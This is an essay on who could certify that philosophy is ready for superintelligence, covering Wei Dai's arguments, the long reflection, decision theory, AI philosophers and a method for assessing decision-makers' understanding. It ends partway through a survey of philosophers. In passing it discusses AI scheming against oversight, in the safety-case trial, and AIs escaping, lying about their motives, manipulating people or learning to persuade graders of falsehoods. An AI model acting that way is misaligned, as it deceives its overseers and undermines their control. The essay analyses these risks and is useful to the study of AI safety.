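# Who could certify that philosophy is ready for superintelligence

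## What philosophical readiness would be and why anyone would certify it

Humanity is philosophically ready for superintelligence if people understand enough philosophy that building it would not make a grave philosophical error permanent. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every field. Some writers on AI hold that humanity is not ready and ought to be before anyone builds such a system. They have in mind questions about what is valuable, how to make decisions, which beings are conscious and how to reason well.

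If building superintelligence has to wait until people understand the philosophical questions well enough, then at some point someone has to declare that they do, and others have to act on that. This is hard because most of the questions are conceptual, meaning that they have no accessible right answer to check against and no agreed method, though arguments can still make progress on them. Even if the person who declares such a question settled is right, no experiment will confirm it later.

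### Superintelligence, alignment and lock-in

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. The philosopher David Chalmers retells Good's argument in *The Singularity*: designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. If this happened quickly, people would have little time to notice that they had started the process with a mistaken idea of its purpose.

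Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend, but this definition leaves open what the target should be. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds significant differences between AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some humans are sadists. An engineer who could align a system with any target would still have to choose one, and engineering does not settle that choice.

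Lock-in occurs when a decision or value is fixed so that later correction is impossible or very unlikely. Most mistakes can be corrected. For example, a parliament can repeal a bad law, and people can reject their parents' morals. But if a superintelligence acted on a mistaken theory of value, the mistake might be impossible to correct, because the superintelligence would judge any proposed correction by that same theory and would have the power to act on its judgment.

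### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and digital currency, has made the case for many years. The central text, Dai (2019), *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, is about a page long. Dai starts from the premises that a good long-term future requires getting many philosophical questions right and that these questions are hard for humans. Dai then claims that people know of only a few ways to get them right in a world with powerful AI, and that something will probably go wrong with each. Even assuming that everything else about the AI goes well, Dai concludes that a good future is harder to reach than it looks.

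Dai lists the questions in other posts. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai argues that an AI shaping the universe for the best must know which arrangements of matter are valuable. That knowledge would have to come from moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. The AI would also need sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, or it could keep making bad decisions "for eternity". *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (August 2019) has a more concrete list, which includes how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences, whether a universe capable of far more computation deserves far more concern, and whether people who receive the benefits of AI would use them well if they relied on their own philosophical judgment. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've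 tried to legibilize*, again includes probability theory, decision theory and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true).

Readers of Dai's August 2019 list disagreed about what belonged on it. One agreed that philosophers could make important contributions to AI safety, but offered a list that barely overlapped with Dai's and began with the question of what it is for a system to have goals. Another thought several of Dai's questions had already been settled, with disappointing answers: no argument for an ethical theory could ever be rigorous enough to establish it. So two people who both insist that philosophy be ready can have different subjects in mind.

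Dai often describes the stakes as "astronomical waste", the gap between the value the reachable universe could hold and the value it ends up holding. One critic objected that the phrase comes from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. Dai replied that someone who cared only about preventing suffering would face the same philosophical problems, but would be trying to avoid astronomical suffering. The reply works for any view on which the size of the future matters a great deal, but it has less force for someone who would be content with a decent life for people on Earth.

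As for the routes to success, Dai at first saw three:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding in, so that the AI can do the rest.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.

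Other people later suggested two more. In the first, humanity could stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. This is a version of the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. In the second, builders could make AIs corrigible, or open to correction by their users, and hope that enough users care about philosophy to keep their share of the future safe until people find the answers.

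The 2019 post gives its reasons for pessimism in one sentence, citing competitive pressure, poor coordination and human weaknesses. The 2013 post argues in more detail that the first route is hard, because philosophers have made slow progress over centuries and programming in the solutions would mean anticipating every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. One commenter called the whole post an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that these were only the routes people had thought of so far, and that a long search that finds nothing easy is evidence of difficulty. It is some evidence, but few people have searched. Dai granted in 2013 that there was no strong evidence that the second route was superhumanly difficult, because so few had tried it, and complained in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) that virtually nobody else was interested.

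### Copying philosophers or understanding philosophy

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. Dai's 2013 post contrasts two ways of using it. A "black-box" AI would draw on the minds of human philosophers without its builders understanding what philosophers do when they philosophize. The builders of a "white-box" AI would understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai thinks the black-box approach is risky because people cannot properly test or debug what they do not understand. In some designs, the AI would also have to become superhumanly powerful before it produced any philosophy, which rules out a safe trial.

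*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which Dai posted on the same day as the 2019 argument, explains why philosophical reasoning is hard to copy. It divides that reasoning into three activities. Philosophers propose new ideas and arguments, evaluate the ones they have, and change through the experience in ways that affect how they propose and evaluate next time. Machine learning might be able to copy the evaluation. But there are few examples of really new ideas to train on, and the changes inside a philosopher's head leave no record. A system that had learned only to evaluate could search for the arguments it scored highest, but Dai sees no reason to be confident that it would reach the conclusions human philosophers eventually would.

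The same post compares philosophy to a theoretical computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. The machine counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops editing and the final output is correct, but someone reading the output cannot tell whether the editing is over. If philosophy works like this, it may well reach the truth, but a person responsible for announcing this would have no way of knowing when it had happened.

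A commenter asked Dai how anyone could know that metaphilosophy was solved. The commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and gaining confidence if they kept agreeing with each other and with humans reasoning under protected conditions. Dai replied that all the models could fail on a class of problems that nobody yet knew existed. Dai's preferred standard is an understanding of philosophy at least as good as the present understanding of mathematics or science.

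### The call for a long pause

In 2025 and 2026, Dai argued that some of these problems probably cannot be brought to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. For example, treating AI systems decently may depend on understanding consciousness. Protecting people from machine persuasion may require metaphilosophy, because the defender has to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Dai expects the work on metaphilosophy to take at least decades, judging by how long metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics have taken. Neither field is finished, so the comparison gives only a lower bound. In 2019, Dai thought it fairly likely that a long reflection would need at least a hundred years.

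In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) asks advocates of a pause, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" Dai answers that humans should first fix their own flaws, which include lacking a workable moral framework, being weak at philosophy and long-range strategy, and falling too readily for plausible arguments. People also overrate their own competence in these matters. This work has no end date and may fail. Dai is hopeful because humanity has made this kind of progress over very long periods, though how it did so is somewhat mysterious. Critics could object that such a pause uses an unsolvable problem as a reason never to build superintelligence.

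Toby Ord, the philosopher who set out the long reflection in *The Precipice*, commented beneath *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He had always imagined the reflection coming before superintelligence and ideally lasting thousands of years, with only radical technologies and choices held back in the meantime. He also remarked in passing that he was not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. This is a serious difficulty for certification, because a body asked to rule that humans are no longer bad at philosophy would first need to know what the claim means.

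### Whether philosophy has to come first

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued against the view that philosophy had to come before AI. He was commenting on Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a technical post on how machines learn human values. People used to hold that view, he wrote, because they thought building AI would lock in the answers to philosophical questions. His tentative view was that philosophical errors would do only modest harm in total "over the next subjective century". ("Subjective" presumably counts time as minds experience it, so fast digital minds could get through the century in far fewer calendar years.) He was much more confident that metaphilosophy and the control of AI are separate problems, and that worries about one should not hold up work on the other. He allowed for exceptions, such as the question of how much extinction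 risk to accept for the sake of speed.

Christiano gave no calculation to support his claim that the loss would be modest. The claim is compatible with much of what Dai says, since an error can do little harm for a century but be disastrous if it then becomes permanent. They disagree about whether people can build powerful AI that stays under control and leaves the philosophical answers open. If people can, the philosophical work may come later, with AI's help.

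Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended that possibility in the comments on the 2019 argument. He was most optimistic that alignment plus enough overseers who cared about the questions would "just work", though he was very uncertain. Dai objected that the overseers' own values might not survive the process. Companies compete to please users, some of whom will want risky things, and even an honest question from an AI might shift the views of the person who answers it. Shah thought a cautious overseer could have the AI hold back such questions until the two of them understood the danger, and asked why they could not also work on metaphilosophy together. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so an AI built before much progress on it would probably be of little help, while technology sped ahead. Shah suspected the opposite, because he thought humans are only just capable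 of philosophy and machines might have more room to improve on them there than in engineering. He called his intuitions on this extremely fragile. Neither had evidence to settle the question in 2019, and it matters a lot because an AI that is good at philosophy would shorten the wait that Dai asks for.

A commenter named William_S asked how much philosophy a "pretty good" future needs, as opposed to the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that the requirement is low and humanity gets lucky, but thought it unwise to rely on that. What counts as readiness would therefore depend on the goal. People might have to rule out only the worst errors to avoid disaster, but answer questions about universes beyond this one to get the best future.

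There may also be no correct way to do philosophy. A critic raised this under Dai's 2023 post, and Dai agreed that it was a real possibility and that more people should study it. Another reader drew a lesson from this that the critic had not intended. If no method is correct, the reader argued, people still have to decide which methods they endorse, and they should do so before handing the reasoning to machines smarter than themselves.

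### Criterion, measure, certifier and default rule

Arguments about readiness tend to confuse the criterion, the measure and the certifier, which drug approval keeps separate. The criterion is the condition that must hold, which for a drug is that it does patients more good than harm. Nobody can observe this directly for every future patient, so the regulator relies on a measure, something observable that stands in for the criterion. Trial results are one measure, and a fall in blood pressure, taken as a sign of fewer strokes to come, is another. The certifier is the person or body whose verdict that the criterion is met has practical force, such as a drug agency, as opposed to a professor who publishes a favorable review.

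The default rule determines what happens when the certifier gives no verdict. In the United States, a 1938 law let a company sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration had not objected within a set period. Since 1962 the company has had to wait for approval, so without a verdict the drug stays off the market.

Possible criteria for philosophical readiness range from full solutions to the mere ability to correct mistakes later, and include Dai's comparison with mathematics. A measure of readiness is harder to find, and it may stop tracking readiness once people are rewarded for scoring well on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Choosing a certifier is also a problem, because one of the flaws Dai lists is that people overrate their philosophical competence, which is what a certifier would have to judge. Several certifiers could be worse than one, because if any of them can approve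 building superintelligence alone, the most optimistic judgment decides. This effect is known as the unilateralist's curse.

A drug agency can also watch volunteers take a drug before it rules, and withdraw the drug if the ruling proves wrong. A ruling on philosophy could not be reversed after lock-in. The certifier of philosophy may also fail to notice what is missing. Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), expects company leaders and governments to hold back an AI while a problem they can understand remains visibly open, but not because of problems too obscure for them to notice. A certifier working through a list of known questions would likewise miss problems that aren't on the list, and could pass every item in good faith.

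No law currently requires anyone to obtain a verdict on philosophy before training a more powerful system, so developers can proceed without one. Under Dai's proposal, they could not proceed until a certifier approved, which might take decades or longer. A certifier who could never be sure would therefore have the same effect as one who always said no.

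## What could count as being ready

Whether a certifier could ever be sure depends on what the certifier has to be sure of. Writers on AI have proposed, or come close to proposing, five criteria:

1. Solved problems: every problem on an agreed list has a correct answer, and people have good grounds for accepting it.
2. Understood method: people understand philosophical reasoning well enough to tell whether a piece of it is sound, even if it comes from an AI more intelligent than they are.
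3. Capable AI: AI systems reason about philosophy at least as well as the best human philosophers.
4. Open questions: building superintelligence would not lock in an answer to any question that remains unresolved, so the answers can wait.
5. Informed deciders: the people who decide whether to build understand the decision well enough to answer for it.

A useful criterion for being ready would have three properties. First, if engineers can align the system, meeting the criterion would make it safe to build superintelligence, where "safe" means that no grave philosophical error would become permanent. Second, someone could tell when people had met it. Third, people could meet it in a finite time.

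### A test case: two copies of an AI

Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, is on Dai's lists of unsolved problems. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith names it as a subject where a wrong approach by AIs could be catastrophic, because it would affect how they behave in conflicts and negotiations. Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, but the views in the piece are his own.

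Software is easy to copy, so an AI may soon have to deal with copies of itself. Suppose two copies work for rival companies and so have different goals. They cannot communicate, and each must either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 3 units of whatever it values. If both defect, each gains 1. If only one defects, the defector gains 5 and the other gains nothing.

Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its choice brings about. Neither copy can affect what the other does, and defecting scores higher in either case (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects), so the agent defects. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also treats its choice as evidence of what the other copy will do, and the two will probably choose alike. If they do so with probability p, cooperating scores 3p on average and defecting scores p + 5(1 − p), which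 is 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

No experiment would settle which theory is right. Two evidential agents would end up with 3 each and two causal agents with 1 each, but defenders of the causal theory already accept this. They reply that each causal agent still did the best it could, given what the other was going to do, so the dispute is about what "best" means. An AI in this position can't wait for philosophers to agree, because it has to choose one action or the other.

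### Solved problems

A list of problems has the advantage that anyone can count how many have answers. The count doesn't show whether the answers are right, however. Agreement among philosophers is the obvious thing to check instead, but it is at best an indicator of correctness. The list would also have to include every problem that matters.

Settling even one question tends to raise others. Suppose that philosophers settled on evidential decision theory. The AI would still need a value for p, which is hard to estimate when the other system is a later version of itself or a copy with different memories. It would also have to know whether an agent chooses one act at a time or a policy for all situations of the same kind. People who accept the same theory can disagree about this and so act differently.

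Philosophers have argued about choices like Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In that problem, a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of what the agent will do. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* points out that humanity has worked on some other problems for hundreds or even thousands of years without reaching a final answer.

Requiring philosophical problems to be "solved" may be too strict. A commenter on Dai's 2019 argument, who had a background in physics, gave the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. It became the most precise theory in physics even though, the commenter wrote, its mathematics is still inconsistent. The commenter suspected that alignment could likewise make adequate progress without resolving all the philosophical difficulties. This is a good reason not to demand perfect foundations for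 everything. But physicists could trust a theory with bad foundations because its predictions matched their measurements, and the case of the two copies offers nothing comparable to measure.

### Understood method

Mathematicians can often check a proof that they could never have found. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* says that a proof ends a mathematical debate, perhaps after a few rounds of repairs, but that a philosophical debate might not end after any fixed number of rounds. If people understood philosophical reasoning well enough to check it as they check proofs, they would no longer need a complete list of problems. An AI could propose an answer to each new problem, and people could check its argument. This would do most of what is needed to make superintelligence safe, provided that the AI acted only on reasoning that had passed this check.

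The same post gives a historical reason to think this possible. Philosophers once worked on scientific questions one by one, and later worked out methods for answering them. They did something similar for mathematics by developing logic, and for individual decisions by developing decision theory. Decision theory is an awkward example, however, because it gives contradictory advice to two copies of an AI.

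AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* describes the method more specifically. It argues that the core of philosophical reasoning is a set of mental algorithms for breaking a subject down into valid higher-level concepts, and it proposes starting by formalizing them. Researchers could then test the formalized algorithms against history. For example, given what people knew before physics became a separate science, the algorithms should produce something like the concepts that physicists adopted. Success would be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence that the algorithms work in subjects such as decision theory, where nobody yet knows which concepts will last.

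The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that people exaggerate how different philosophy is from other fields. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarizes his view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics and computer science. If he is right, people may be able to check philosophical work without a special theory of philosophical method, just as mathematicians checked proofs reliably long before anyone formalized logic. But people can check the steps of a philosophical argument more easily than its premises. Both arguments about the two copies are valid, but they start from different views of what an agent should take into account, and no rule of logic favors either view.

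It would also be hard to know when people had understood the method. Dai objected that models of philosophical reasoning could agree and still share a blind spot. But the commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* who had suggested comparing models did not require identical answers, only that each model's answers be "okay and not disastrous to accept" by the others' standards. That aim is more realistic, and it might work for the two copies while the stakes are small. When the stakes are high, a causal reasoner might expect a cooperative AI to be exploited disastrously, and an evidential reasoner might expect causal AIs to ruin each other.

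### Capable AI

If AIs became excellent philosophers, people might be able to leave the work to them. Carlsmith thinks this has two requirements. An AI must be able to do philosophy in a way humans would endorse on reflection, and it must be disposed to do philosophy that way when it acts. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability by default, and worries more about the disposition. An AI that could write a good paper on honesty might still apply some other standard in an unfamiliar case.

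Carlsmith calls this "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their present moral concepts to this case in several ways, and they may care which way an AI chooses even if only human psychology favors one over another. He grants that different people might endorse different ways of reasoning, so any comparison with "the best humans" depends on which humans set the standard.

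In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful that there are right answers and that machines can find them. He gives odds of about 60% that AIs could in principle answer the major moral questions correctly. Part of his argument is that humans already know things they cannot verify, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Evolution gave people this ability without selecting for philosophy, and AI developers could select for it directly.

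Adelstein's essay also shows why equaling the best humans would not be enough. Adelstein predicts that AIs that were merely very sharp philosophers would probably still lose most of the value the future could have, because philosophers are far from agreeing on the hard questions and such AIs probably would be too. In the case of the two copies, an AI as good as the best causal decision theorist would defect and one as good as the best evidential decision theorist would cooperate, yet both would meet the criterion. Adelstein still thinks such AIs would make better decisions than people would by default. That may be true, but decisions that are better than the default can still lock in a grave error.

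Dai has raised the further problem that developers may spend more on technical ability than on philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical ability. An AI could then match the best philosophers while far exceeding the best engineers, and dangerous technologies would develop faster than the wisdom to handle them.

While an AI remains at or below human level, people can compare it with philosophers using measures such as test scores. Beyond that level, Adelstein describes two ways to continue. In the first, a ladder, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The AIs that do best then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people and AIs being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as readers can when they read a great philosopher. Adelstein admits that the ladder might not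 lead to the truth, because an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian could be equally skilled. Graders can also be fooled, and training on their grades could teach an AI to persuade philosophers of falsehoods. On a podcast from Forethought, a research organization, the host Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI. Developers would train several AIs with different rules of reasoning, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, as in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, though skill at checkable questions might not carry over.

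A good track record almost certainly would not settle the case of the two copies. Causal and evidential decision theory give the same advice in most ordinary situations, so a good record in those situations cannot show which theory is right. Developers could instead score AIs by their winnings in games against copies of themselves, and the AIs that follow evidential theory would win more. But causal theorists say that winnings are the wrong test in such games, so by choosing this test the developers would already have decided which theory is right.

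### Open questions

Some people, including Carlsmith, think none of this has to come first. He agrees that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, ethics and decision theory, but he denies that people need those answers now, or even a procedure they are confident will produce them. He thinks they need to take the next few steps well, as they have always had to. People constantly get ethical questions wrong, and society still functions. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, escaping or lying about its motives, are also easy to recognize as bad without sophisticated philosophy.

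This criterion guarantees safety by definition, because if building superintelligence locked in no answer to an unresolved question, no philosophical error would become permanent. But it is hard to show that people can meet it. Carlsmith lists exceptions and develops one of them, manipulation, at length. Suppose an AI can predict how a person will respond to every possible way of putting a question, and it has to find out whether a certain kind of influence would be manipulative. It could ask the person, but they will say yes if it explains the matter one way and no if it explains it another way, so it has to decide what manipulation is before it can ask. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation by AIs could be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. His other exceptions include early decisions about settling space and governing the world.

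The AI with a copy might get by with a stopgap, such as cooperating with exact copies, making no permanent agreements and leaving the theory for later. This would work as long as nobody insisted on a permanent agreement. An AI that made one could lock in more than it intended. It might promise to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and define "wiser" in terms of the theory of probability it uses today. If it later rejected that theory, the promise would still bind it to the old one.

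#### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed the best-known way of keeping questions open. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's remarks on it from two 2018 interviews. MacAskill notes that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, and infers that people today are probably making moral errors just as deep. He therefore thinks humanity should reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and build a society that can reflect while keeping as many options open as possible. Then perhaps ten billion people could spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. This would be a tiny part of a history that might last billions of years, and MacAskill compares it to thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

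AIs would help by supplying arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans made the judgments, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a powerful AI to find out what is right and then do it, although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts. If well-informed people with all that time still failed to agree, he would begin to doubt that there was a fact to find. The result might then be a compromise in which different parts of civilization pursue different values.

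In Ord's book *The Precipice*, the reflection is the second of three stages. Humanity first has to reach safety from existential catastrophe, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, quotes proposed lengths for the reflection ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. None of these figures comes with a condition for stopping.

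The order of events matters for certification. Ord puts the reflection before superintelligence, so it could be a condition for building superintelligence. In one of the 2018 interviews, however, MacAskill described AIs running the economy before the reflection was over. On this view, powerful AI may come first, and people would have to be confident beforehand that it would leave the important questions open.

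#### The objection about irreversible choices

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker (2020) argues that humanity cannot put off its irreversible choices until it has reached safety. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, for example, people might need a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to have either is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer. MacAskill imagines that people may have enhanced their intelligence by then, but whether humans should alter themselves is another such question.

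The reflection would then have to last. Stocker points out that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, all of which would have to give up benefits for people in the distant future. Any group that stopped waiting and settled the galaxy first could gain enormously, and if everyone expected somebody to do so, no one would have much reason to wait. Preventing this might take an authoritarian government, and people might keep waiting only if they lived long enough to see the end, which would again settle in advance something they were meant to reflect on.

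Stocker considers the reply that the reflection need not be long. By one estimate, all the human thinking in history amounts to about 10^36 computations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10^42 every second. If philosophy only needs computing power, the reflection might take days. Stocker answers that humanity would first have to build the computer, and could make an irreversible mistake while doing so. This answer is even stronger when the question is whether to build superintelligence, because the machine that would do the reflecting is the one people are deciding whether to build.

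Stocker grants that people may be able to repair some of the damage, such as harm to the environment, and mainly doubts that they could undo changes to human nature and some political reforms. Even a world government might not be permanent, since people have dissolved empires. Enhancement is the harder case, because the enhanced people would themselves judge whether it had been a mistake.

Still, Stocker's argument defeats the criterion if "nothing" means nothing at all. People could weaken it to locking in as little as possible, and the EA Forum's entry suggests this when it describes unavoidable trade-offs between reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open. But a certifier would then have to decide how much lock-in is too much and which options matter most, which requires the kind of judgment about value that people were hoping to postpone.

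Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes at length, questions how much keeping options open is worth under moral views that give priority to preventing bad outcomes. He argues that careful altruists who control the future and are willing to change their minds will avoid most of those outcomes anyway. He worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. Leaving a question open helps only if the people who later answer it are able and willing to answer it well.

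#### Handing the questions to AIs

AIs may have to answer the philosophical questions that we leave for later. Suppose engineers succeed in building AIs that want what their makers want and excel at everything with checkable answers. These AIs then have to decide whether to make a deal with a distant civilization that they can only reason about, which is the kind of question their makers left to them. They want to act on the most reasonable decision theory but don't know which one that is, and when they look up what their makers thought, they find that most of the makers never settled on one.

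The natural next step is to ask what the makers would have concluded with more information and time. Philosophers call this idealizing a person's views, and they disagree about how to do it. If the order in which people hear arguments affects what they believe, someone has to choose the order. Someone also has to decide which changes of mind would count as progress and which as manipulation or drift. The makers left these questions open too, so the AIs would have to answer some of the questions they were told to defer before they could follow that instruction.

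The same difficulty came up in the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, where a reader doubted that anyone could specify a process of reasoning to protect and run indefinitely, with complete confidence that it would reach the right outcome. Dai imagined putting the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe place with no time pressure, free to delegate to other methods of reasoning when they saw fit. Dai did not think this would be hugely difficult to specify, but admitted to not having the details. These include the right rules for how the people should treat each other, which could well determine the conclusions they reach.

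So the answers can perhaps wait, but from the start the AIs need some standard for finding them. Carlsmith could reply that people have never had a full theory of ideal reflection and have still learned from their mistakes. That is reassuring only if AIs would also correct a bad starting point. They might notice that their standards led to absurd results. But if each generation of AIs judged its successors by the standards it had inherited, they could mistake a flaw in those standards for good judgment indefinitely. Nobody knows which would happen, and a certifier would have to know before declaring that the questions could safely stay open.

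### Informed deciders

Even if philosophy remains unsettled, people could insist that whoever decides to build superintelligence understand the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this. It covers decisions about advanced AI in general and starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think it is becoming less reliable evidence, because reviewers are pressed to work fast and because AI can write documents that look coherent even if no human understands them.

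Their method requires a decision-maker to understand four things:

- the safety justification, which is the argument and evidence that the system is safe
- the system in context, which includes its surroundings and the controls on it
- the decision itself, including what it is for and what happens if it is wrong
- the choice of frame, which is the reason for facing this decision instead of an alternative.

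The choice of frame acts as a gate. Someone could understand everything else perfectly and be answering the wrong question.

Experts then write an Understanding Basis, a document that explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. They check that the argument is coherent and rests on evidence. They look for simplifications that are not literally true and ask whether each is true enough for the purpose. They also compare the argument with outside knowledge and explain any surprising differences. Finally, they search for omissions, because leaving out awkward facts can make an argument look coherent.

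The decision-maker responds with a Personal Understanding Statement, which makes the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". To support the claim, the decision-maker must show that they can reason through the case, explain it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it, and say how to revise it. Tests include finding errors that an expert has planted and writing down a prediction before learning the answer. The decision-maker may take parts of the case on trust, but must say which parts and why the trust is justified. A register lists everything the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the decision-maker must fill the gap, find someone to trust on that point, or decline to decide.

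#### The two trials

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. For the first, they invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. Four people, whose backgrounds included safety engineering and philosophy, played the experts and decision-makers over twelve weeks. They started with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. The safety case was unsuitable for RobotCorp because it relied on oversight that exists inside Google, and because reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

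The team could not justify using the agent as first planned, so it added controls and changed the decision to only whether RobotCorp should keep investing in safety work. Barrett and colleagues consider it a success that their method led to these changes, and for an engineering project they are right. The case also shows that people who cannot justify a decision may replace it with an easier one. One participant feared that this would start a long, perhaps infinite, series of similar decisions.

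The statements were more candid than most official documents. One participant said they had no idea where the safety case's target of 1 in 10,000 came from, although the decision depended on it. Another worried that a good argument could make people feel they understood it before they did.

The other trial used the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for an international treaty against building superintelligence. The team broke the argument into four claims: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that it would not be aligned with human survival, that it would overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure would be final. When the team examined the frame, it found that the book argues much less fully for a treaty as the best response, and for the need for governments to act now, than for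 these four claims. The team also suspected that nobody could settle every serious objection to the main argument.

#### What the trials left untested

The team designed tests of understanding for RobotCorp, but nobody has taken them. Each of the four team members covered only one of the four things a decision-maker has to understand, and decision-makers would grade themselves on some of the tests. Nobody could weigh the evidence for RobotCorp's new controls because it did not exist yet. For the book's argument, the team only sketched an Understanding Basis and had no time for a personal statement. The decision-makers for that argument would be heads of government, who would have to trust advisers who trust other advisers. Barrett and colleagues note that expertise is harder to vouch for when the system does not exist.

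Barrett and colleagues also explain why superintelligence is a hard case for their method. Engineers can test an existing machine and judge an unbuilt one by its predecessors. Because superintelligence would be unprecedented, people can't check either the conclusion or the argument against experience, and can only judge the quality of the reasoning and of the process that produced agreement. Barrett and colleagues recommend proceeding in small steps that increase understanding, which works only if no step is irreversible.

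A head of government who filled in the register honestly would have to list the problem of the two copies, and record that the leader partly understands decision theory and that the decision depends on it. The leader could then decline to build superintelligence, trust an expert, or wait for philosophers to solve the problem, which is the criterion of solved problems again. Because the best experts disagree, the leader would need a reason to trust one over another.

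The tests could expose a leader who doesn't know what is at stake. A leader who passed every test could still make a terrible decision, because understanding the stakes doesn't guarantee choosing well. But the tests come closer to something a certifier could observe than anything the other four criteria offer.

| Criterion | Would meeting it make building safe? | Could anyone tell? | Could people meet it in finite time? |
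|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems | Only if the list is complete | They could count the answers but not confirm them | Unknown; some problems have been open for millennia |
| Understood method | Mostly, if the AI acts only on reasoning that people have checked | Partly; the checks could miss whole kinds of problem | Unknown |
| Capable AI | No; the best philosophers disagree | Roughly, up to human level | Probably |
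| Open questions | Yes, by definition | No; some questions are still unnoticed | Not in full, if reaching safety takes irreversible choices |
| Informed deciders | No; an informed decision can be wrong | Perhaps, but nobody has taken the tests | Plausibly for ordinary systems; unclear for superintelligence |

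## Whether agreement among philosophers could be the test

A certifier who cannot check philosophical answers could check whether philosophers agree on them. The certifier would count philosophy as ready on a question once experts largely agree on the answer. The criterion would still be that the answer is right, and agreement would be the way to measure that. People often rely on expert agreement in fields they can't judge for themselves, and some proposed bans on superintelligence would be lifted only after a "broad scientific consensus". Agreement is also easy to observe, because anyone can ask philosophers what they think.

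### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed philosophers twice. In 2009 they sent 30 multiple-choice questions to the 1,974 faculty members of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that 931 of them, or 47%, replied. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) describes the second survey, for which Bourget and Chalmers wrote to 7,685 philosophers around the world in 2020 and offered up to 100 questions. Those outside the main English-speaking countries had to have published in English to be included. Only 1,785 people, or 23%, completed the survey.

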